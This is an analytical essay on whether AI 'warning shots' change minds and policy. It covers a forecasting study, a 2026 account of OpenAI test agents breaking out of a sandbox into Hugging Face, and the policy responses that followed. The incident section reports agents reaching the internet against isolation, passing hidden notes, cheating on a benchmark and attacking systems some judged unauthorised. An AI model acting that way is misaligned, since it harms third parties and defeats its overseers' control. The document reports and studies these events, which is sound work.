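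Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main evidence that societies respond badly to shocks. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more deadly or contagious. Scientists could not agree whether a laboratory leak had started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that one had should have been enough to end the riskiest research, which employs few people and has brought little benefit. By August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it, but most of it continued around the world, and the subject had become more political.

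Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a shock that led to drastic action against the wrong target. After 9/11, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks to justify doing so, though Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians could similarly use a minor accident with a weak AI to ban superintelligence, if enough of them already wanted a ban. This example suggests that the plans people have ready may matter more than what the event shows. It also makes Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to prepare now sensible even for someone who expects plenty of warnings.

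Their comparison with spaceflight gives a good reason to doubt that accidents will teach developers to build safe superintelligence. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers cannot trace a model's misbehaviour in this way, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. The comparison is less convincing as an argument about bans, because a government can stop the work that led to a failure without understanding the failure.

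### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In 2026 some advocates of a halt to frontier AI development listed eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet to produce an effective response. They judged several possible events against these conditions. The table simplifies their reasoning about a pandemic that somebody starts with AI's help and a cyberattack that uses AI against critical infrastructure, such as power or water.

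| Condition | What it requires | Pandemic | Infrastructure attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Timely | People still have time to respond | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral | The harm makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | It happens too fast for people to get used to it | Yes | Doubtful |
| Unexpected | It surprises those who need convincing | Yes | Doubtful |
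| Attributed to AI | People believe AI played a real part | Probably not | Probably |
| Causes backlash | People turn against further AI development | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Response available | Advocates have a workable policy ready | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

A pandemic would be horrifying, but people might never learn that AI had helped to cause it. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and they don't know where the 1918 flu began. An AI-designed virus might carry no sign of its design. The best evidence would probably be the attacker's conversations with a model, but the company running the model might have deleted them or might prefer to hide them. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and models, or avoid monitored models.

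Even with proof, people would want AI's help to design vaccines and track the disease, so the pandemic could speed up AI development. A severe one could also keep governments busy for years while AI companies carried on almost as before. COVID-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, yet countries have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.

AI's part in attacks on infrastructure is relatively easy to detect. In 2025 Anthropic discovered a hacking operation in which its own coding agent did most of the work, and when hackers breached nine Mexican government agencies, the speed of their changes to the code was a clear sign of AI. But people may not recognise such attacks as a warning, because they have been hearing about cyberattacks for years and the damage could grow so gradually that no single attack stands out.

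How strongly people react to a cyberattack seems to depend more on the disruption it causes than on the attackers' technical skill. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but few people outside computer security remember it.

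Backlash is again the hardest condition to meet. After discovering in 2025 that Claude had been used in cyberattacks, Anthropic defended continuing to develop such models by saying that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defence. If a hostile state were behind an attack, most people would be angrier at that state than at AI developers. Continued disruption could eventually convince people that AI defences don't work, but that might take many attacks.

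Gradual change can draw little reaction, as it already has with armed robots. Ukrainian forces captured a position in April 2026 using only unmanned machines, and the press treated robot assaults as defence-industry news. Ukraine's military says robots have cut its casualties by up to 30 per cent, which gives people a reason to want more robots.

### Whether one event has to meet them all

An event with an independent 70 per cent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions would have only a 6 per cent chance of meeting them all. But history does not support requiring all eight for an effective warning. After a scientific report, several countries banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though there had been no sudden or visceral disaster. A backlash also doesn't require people to identify the cause accurately. Chernobyl turned many people against nuclear power in general,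 although Soviet mishandling deserved much of the blame.

COVID-19 was visceral, sudden and unexpected for most people, and still led to little prevention. These three conditions seem neither necessary nor sufficient. They probably matter more when the response is expensive, as a halt to AI development would be. Time to respond is harder to do without, because an event after the point of no return can't help, however much it frightens people. A ready policy also matters a great deal, and it is the condition advocates can most influence before an event.

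Requiring surprise is also strange because surprise measures how much an event changes people's minds, when what matters is what they believe afterwards. Someone who already expects AI disasters will not be surprised by one, but their mind does not need changing.

Several weaker events could also combine to serve as a warning. A minor attack with clear logs might establish that AI agents can break into a utility, and a long blackout with an uncertain cause might show how bad such a break-in could be. One respondent in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* objects to requiring that a single event change the minds of half of sceptics, since COVID-19 would probably fail the same test for pandemics. The respondent expects many visible failures, such as AI employees embezzling money and AI assistants threatening their users, to convince most people that there is a serious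 problem.

How much a series of failures changes people's minds depends on how they treat the later ones. Suppose somebody gives a 1 per cent chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. If they then see five incidents that each double the odds, the chance rises to 24 per cent. But if only the first incident doubles the odds and the other four raise them by a tenth each, because such incidents are now familiar, it rises to just 3 per cent. Giving the later incidents less weight is partly justified when all five are examples of the same fault, but it is a mistake when they involve different faults or when the later ones show much greater ability.

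People also need to hear about the same events. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that political groups now get such different information that they may no longer all hear the same warning. Safety researchers would make this worse by presenting every odd result as a warning shot, because people would then be less likely to believe them about a real one.

### What would change sceptics' minds

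One way round Branwen's objection is to ask sceptics beforehand what would convince them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that did this, conducted with the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent records, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

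For eight weeks in April and May 2023 the two sides read, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament had not moved either side much.

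Joint projects between academic opponents seem to go somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and most of the rest said it was complicated. But those scholars could often run an experiment together, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues then asked how likely various events were, nearly all of them by 2030, and what each side would believe if they happened. These are the median answers for five of the events:

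| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Risk of catastrophe if it happens, sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 17% | 0.25% | 32% |
| AI causes two disasters within three years, the second much larger | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
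| AI solves one of mathematics' most famous open problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |

An event that killed more than three times as many people as 9/11 would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk to 0.25 per cent. The concerned side's estimate would rise by more, so the gap between them would grow from about 25 percentage points to about 32. The ratio of the concerned side's estimate to the sceptics' would fall from 250 to 128. Clear evidence would have to bring the two sides much closer than this.

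The event in the mathematics row happened in 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Neither the sceptics nor the concerned group had expected it to matter much, and the sceptics had thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did. Harm and dangerous behaviour would change the sceptics' views more than impressive feats would.

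The question about AI copying itself and evading shutdown reduced the expected disagreement more than any other, but only by about 5 per cent, or one percentage point. Most of that reduction would come from not finding these abilities. For the typical pair of opponents, finding them would widen the gap from 22.7 points to 30.3. Not finding them would narrow it to 19.2, because the concerned side would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without their appearing.

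Sceptics seem stubborn partly because of arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it to 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent estimate already accounts for the full 0.1 per cent. Such a person must regard anything that would greatly change their mind as unlikely. A tenfold rise is a large change in this sense, even though it leaves the sceptic far below the other side.

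The forecasts were also unstable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on a version of the question about two disasters, their median estimate of the risk after the disasters was 37 per cent, but when they spent an hour on it, the median was 17 per cent. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. A likely reason for the low answers is that two disasters could frighten governments into acting while AI was still weak enough to stop. Participants also misjudged what would change their estimates. The concerned group often expected new policies to make little difference to them, yet three of the six who lowered their estimates during the study did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

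Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what people would believe after several of the events together, so the study can't show whether the effects of warnings accumulate. It does suggest how belief in a warning might spread, because each side's most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If leading safety researchers halved their own estimates, the concerned group's estimate would drop to 6 per cent and the median sceptic's would not change. A warning shot may therefore have to convince a few superforecasters before it convinces other people who think like them.

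Much of the dispute was about timing and how people weigh evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast debates about AI, also finds that opponents differ more in their forecasts and ideas of cause and effect than in their morals. In Tetlock's study, the median sceptic gave 2450 as the year when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median concerned participant gave 2045. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40 per cent. A disaster in 2028 might show sceptics that AI can be dangerous, which many of them already accept, without showing that the worst danger is near.

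However, governments may not need the two sides to agree on the probability of catastrophe. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of people by 2100 was 1 per cent, so by that standard there was a case for strong action in 2023, before any warning event.

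## What people did with the evidence of 2026

In 2023 the sceptics in Tetlock's study had to imagine how they would react to a disturbing event. One happened in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's computers. The mathematical proofs and the security results came the same year. If clear evidence leads to agreement, and agreement leads to action, some of both should have been visible by December.

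### The Hugging Face incident

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had found an intruder in part of its infrastructure and concluded that a system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack without human direction. It did not know which model the agents used or who was running them, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

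Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. These included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models reached the internet anyway, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

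A longer account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows that the trouble began two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a place OpenAI had not meant them to use |
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI notices agents leaving messages and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an investigation and starts repairs; testing later resumes |
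| 10–13 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the agents. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used four accounts belonging to other people on other services and took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

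The agents did all this for a test score, but the break-in did not raise their scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed OpenAI would also check how they had got it.

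OpenAI deactivated the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI also began requiring automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in tests like this one. It had such monitors in July but had not switched them on for these tests, and later found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

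Different people therefore got the same evidence at very different times. A team inside OpenAI saw early signs more than seven weeks before the company understood what was happening, and the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know what that team had seen. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. Outsiders waited longest. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident (Fortune, 2026), and the full account came out five weeks later.

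### A warning shot or a weak sandbox

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Many researchers agreed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) also quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who put more of the blame on OpenAI's engineering. She said that sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers OpenAI relied on, are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never sealed off, because the models could use it to download software. She had previously audited nuclear plant systems, which often have no physical connection to the internet.

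Khlaaf is probably right that better isolation would have stopped the break-in, but weak isolation doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI found that its training had reinforced cheating, that the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks and that they picked up goals from one another. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then helped to do it, while others refused.

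OpenAI also found evidence that helps Khlaaf's case. When it gave models the instructions and software they have in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is more reassuring about the public product than about testing, because developers switch safeguards off to find out the most a model can do. They therefore run their most dangerous tests in the conditions where an escape is most likely.

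An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that from outside the incident felt like a big warning shot, but that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the day before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, it had described another model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. In April Anthropic had disclosed that one of its researchers received an email, while having lunch in a park, from a model that was not supposed to be able to send one. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by late September Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other people's systems without permission, and Meta had reported an escape of its own. These cases make it hard to blame a single careless company. They also suggest that some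 insiders had begun to treat escapes as routine, as NASA's managers did with damaged seals.

The suspicion of hype was mostly about the companies' warnings in general. In June, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Such suspicion is reasonable when a company's own announcement is the only evidence, but less so for the July incident, because the victim discovered the attack and announced it before OpenAI admitted anything.

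OpenAI was not legally required to disclose the incident. California and New York require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered the incident. Laws written for disasters can therefore exclude the near misses that come before them, which are the most useful events as evidence.

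Scored on the eight conditions that advocates of a halt drew up, the incident does well as evidence and badly as a shock.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | It happened |
| Timely | Probably | People can still shut down the models involved |
| Visceral | No | Nobody was hurt, and few people outside the industry use Hugging Face |
| Sudden | Partly | The main attack took a weekend, but insiders had seen earlier escapes |
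| Unexpected | Doubtful | Hugging Face noted that the industry had been forecasting such attacks |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | Both companies agreed on this within five days |
| Causes backlash | Weakly | Both companies concluded that defenders need more AI |
| Response available | Partly | Proposals for slowing AI existed, but the tools to enforce them did not |

The attribution is unusually clear, because OpenAI had the agents' own messages and reasoning. But the incident frightened few people outside the field, and even the victim, Hugging Face, showed little anger. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Hugging Face had used AI to detect and analyse the attack. The commercial models it first tried for the analysis refused to help,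 because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model. It advised other companies to set up a capable model of their own in advance. The advice is sensible, but advocates of a halt had feared that people would treat an AI accident as a reason to deploy more AI.

The incident also partly matched one of the events that Rosenberg's sceptics had considered, the discovery that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. OpenAI's account describes agents gaining resources they had no right to, but not copying themselves or resisting shutdown.

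### What people said

A week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later reached 1,386. They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that abilities might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. Gathering that many names in a week would have been difficult, so the organisers had probably started before the incident became public.

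Sam Altman backed the idea and said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer and that risk prevention needed time to keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days before.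 In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the criticism of the race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

The American public leaned toward slowing AI down. An AP-NORC poll released in October found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. The finding doesn't show how much they would give up for a slower pace or whether the issue would change their vote.

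At the end of November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He wants Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a "Manchester Compact" (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Under it, people would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts would check their work, and AI would stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham was acting on a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. In the passage he read to Parliament, the institute wrote that there is evidence that AI companies are speeding up development by using AI to build their next models, but called how far this will go "highly uncertain" (reproduced in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

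### What they adopted

Governments adopted much less than people asked for. In May, before the incident, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on the review of new models because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed in June set up a voluntary scheme, Fortune (2026) reports.

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. They also promised to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, apparently as a direct result of the summer's escapes. But the accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and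 said the companies should police themselves. Basu notes that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let government agencies or licensed organisations test it, and give independent evaluators roughly the access their own employees have. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and give the government some control over the pace of development. So far this is only one executive's outline, but Anthropic has voluntarily started working with such independent evaluators.

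Britain now has a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and another £500 million for testing frontier models, defending against AI-powered attacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A cyberattack on the government department that pays benefits had also made the subject more urgent. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI.

The strongest government action of the year may have come before the July incident. Parekh writes that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. If so, a government can respond within weeks when it already has the power and the will to act. But these actions affected the sale of finished models, and companies could still train new ones.

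### What changed development

The only slowdowns in training were voluntary ones by the companies. OpenAI's pauses after the July incident were the first large example. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies.

Amodei then announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. Amodei says Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude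 model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. In his outline for a law, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, estimated the effect of these steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days for the six-week delay, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study the waiting periods, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

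| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous abilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
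| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six weeks shrink to a few days because Anthropic's other research continues while one training run waits. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again to every new model. Lifland's figures assume that the waiting periods start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements, assumptions he calls generous. Their effect is still small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

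Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days for each day waited. At that rate, a one-year delay would take a wait of about 174 days. It would probably take longer, because the shorter wait has a larger effect per day (about 2.6 days), which suggests diminishing returns.

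*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day waiting period absurdly short. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. After seeing the details, he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland is less critical, because he thinks practising a waiting period now would make a longer one easier later. Lifland would still rather pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years, whereas Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

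Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", and for Anthropic they are, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can erase much of a company's lead while giving everyone else only a few extra days. This is the strongest reason to doubt that voluntary delays will grow much longer unless rivals match them.

None of these steps has visibly slowed progress in the best AI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, within weeks of describing its pauses, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The best score on the Epoch index rose about twice as fast between June and November as it had over the previous two years. It might have risen even faster without the pauses, but it doesn't yet show the slowdown that some people expected a warning shot to cause.

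### Yudkowsky's predictions

In 2017 Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a running AGI would make it common knowledge that AGI was near. So far he has been right. John Schulman, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the leading companies were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, but the US government has not acted as though it believes this. Even the AI Security Institute, which is worried, won't say how far AI can improve itself. But Yudkowsky's prediction is hard to prove wrong, because if everyone agreed next year that AGI was near, he could say that it had more or less arrived.

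He also expected eminent researchers to go on disagreeing, and they have, though no longer about whether AI can write papers or hold a sensible conversation. Christiano fears an AI takeover within three years, while Tadepalli doubts that AI able to do AI research will lead quickly to superintelligence. Amodei and Lifland agree that the danger is serious but disagree about whether the world needs to slow AI development somewhat or halt it. In 2017 many researchers thought it was decades too early to take up the subject, so opinion has shifted a long way.

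Yudkowsky's prediction about embarrassment held up worst. He thought people would hold back until an alarm made it socially safe to act. That was still partly true in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that it could be difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and aimed to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. By September 2026, the heads of rival companies were calling for a slower pace within hours of one another, and more than a thousand employees had asked, under their own names, for the tools to make a slowdown possible. People who speak up still face criticism. Amodei complains of accusations of hype and "doomerism", and Basu describes him as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters, but his problem now is political opposition rather than embarrassment.

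Competition keeps the companies from slowing down. The employees wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Yudkowsky's test was to imagine that everyone shared one's own estimate and agreed on a policy. In September the heads of the companies came fairly close to sharing an estimate, which made it easy for them to talk, but they still found it hard to act. They had not agreed on a policy, so this was only a partial test, but common knowledge of the danger seems to help less than his essay implies when each company gains by letting the others slow down first.

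His "law of continued failure" held up better. OpenAI found a security problem on 5 July, repaired the parts it understood and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The company's second response was far more thorough, but it came only after a break-in at another company.

### Grace's expectation

Grace expected concern to grow through evidence and conversation, with each person who speaks up making it easier for the next. The public record of 2026 looks a lot like this. Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, the employees asked in July for the tools to carry one out, the heads of the companies called for a slower pace in September, and a prime minister called for an international agreement on human control in November. Each had more power than the one before. No single event prompted them all. OpenAI paused because of an accident, but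 Amodei cited the speed of progress as a reason to slow down and specifically denied that an incident had caused Anthropic's delay.

One of Grace's remedies, a fire warden with the authority to halt a project, now partly exists too. OpenAI is writing clearer rules about who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

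The same process worked badly inside OpenAI before the break-in. In late May a team noticed something wrong, the point at which the first person in Grace's example asks whether anyone else can smell smoke. The people who could have stopped the tests did not understand what it meant until July. Talking about a concern helps only if it reaches someone with the power to act, and in a large company it can stall in many places before it does.

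Her expectation also gives little indication of how quickly people will act. More than four months passed between OpenAI's admission and Anthropic's announcement, and Lifland estimates that the announced delay to pretraining gains two or three days. Concern has so far risen much faster than the action taken in response, though the year's events do not confirm Grace's suspicion that action will come too late.

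### Whether leaders need a disaster

In August 2026 some safety advocates argued against the common assumption that governments will do nothing serious about AI until it kills a large number of people. Some people even hope for such a disaster. The advocates said that Chernobyl and 9/11 are the wrong comparisons, because politicians could wait when the danger did not clearly threaten their own lives. A single AI catastrophe could kill everybody, including politicians, and it might come without a smaller disaster first. The advocates argued that leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power.

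The advocates' main example is nuclear weapons. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union at least claimed to want complete disarmament. They add that concern about AI has grown very quickly since the start of 2026, and that job losses could create the political will to stop AI without an accident. They think most people are inattentive rather than indifferent, so public statements and harmless incidents like the one in July can do much to build that will.

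One critic replied that this overestimates how much logic persuades people. In the critic's view, most people's beliefs about such things are emotional and change when something visceral happens, not when somebody explains a forecast. The critic thought a vivid story about how things could go wrong, or even a video game, might have the same effect as a real disaster. Burnham's speech suggests that a well-placed letter can sometimes be enough, though the attack on the benefits system may also have had a visceral effect on him.

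A worse problem with the nuclear example is that governments took the bomb seriously before they saw one, and responded by building it. The American programme began partly out of fear that Germany would build one first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union talked about disarmament while their arsenals grew, and they didn't agree to a limited ban on nuclear tests until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. A leader who becomes convinced that AI is immensely powerful may likewise decide to get it first. Trump cancelled the signing in May for a similar reason.

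Leaders can therefore act without a disaster, but what they do depends on what they think the danger is. If they fear a rival's AI, strong evidence may make them go faster. They have a reason to cooperate only if they also fear losing control of their own. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small sign that some leaders do have this fear. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis persuaded them they needed one.

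## When it makes sense to wait for more evidence

Almost everyone who argued about AI policy in 2026 wanted better evidence, but they disagreed about what to do before it arrived. Waiting makes sense if acting without it has serious downsides and the evidence will probably arrive before the point of no return. A short calculation shows how serious the downsides must be, and how likely the evidence must be to arrive in time, for waiting to be the better choice.

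### The price worth paying now

Let p be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if nobody acts, and L the loss if it does. Let C be what people give up by acting, such as the benefits of faster AI development. Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, evidence arrives and people act on it before the point of no return. Assume for now that acting by then always prevents the catastrophe.

Someone who acts now pays C whether or not the danger was real. For someone who waits, there are three possibilities:

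- The danger isn't real, and waiting costs nothing. The chance of this is 1 − p.
- The danger is real and people act on the evidence in time, so they pay C later. The chance is pq.
- The danger is real and people don't act in time, so they lose L. The chance is p(1 − q).

The expected cost of waiting is therefore pqC + p(1 − q)L, and acting now is better when

C < pqC + p(1 − q)L

Subtracting pqC from both sides gives C(1 − pq) < p(1 − q)L, and dividing by L and by 1 − pq gives

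C/L < p(1 − q)/(1 − pq)

The right-hand side is the most that acting now is worth, as a share of the loss. If p is 0.2, this maximum is 0.20 when timely evidence is impossible, about 0.11 when q is 0.5, and about 0.024 when q is 0.9.

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Even a good chance of timely evidence doesn't justify waiting if the burden of acting is small compared with the loss. If p is 0.2 and the burden is 1 per cent of the loss, waiting is better only if q is above 96 per cent.

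A sceptic in Tetlock's study wrote that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most people should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. The table shows that, if q is 0.5, this is right for policies that cost less than 0.5 per cent of the loss, but wrong for those that cost between 0.5 and 14 per cent, which are worth adopting only at the higher risk.

People can easily overestimate q, the chance of timely evidence in futures where AI is dangerous, because AI may improve fastest in those futures. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent and the chance of timely evidence is 20 per cent. With slow progress, they are 10 and 80 per cent. The average chance of timely evidence is 50 per cent, but q is only 35 per cent, because three-quarters of the catastrophes happen when progress is fast. Acting now is then worth up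 to 14 per cent of the loss, compared with 11 per cent if q were 50 per cent.

### What the model leaves out

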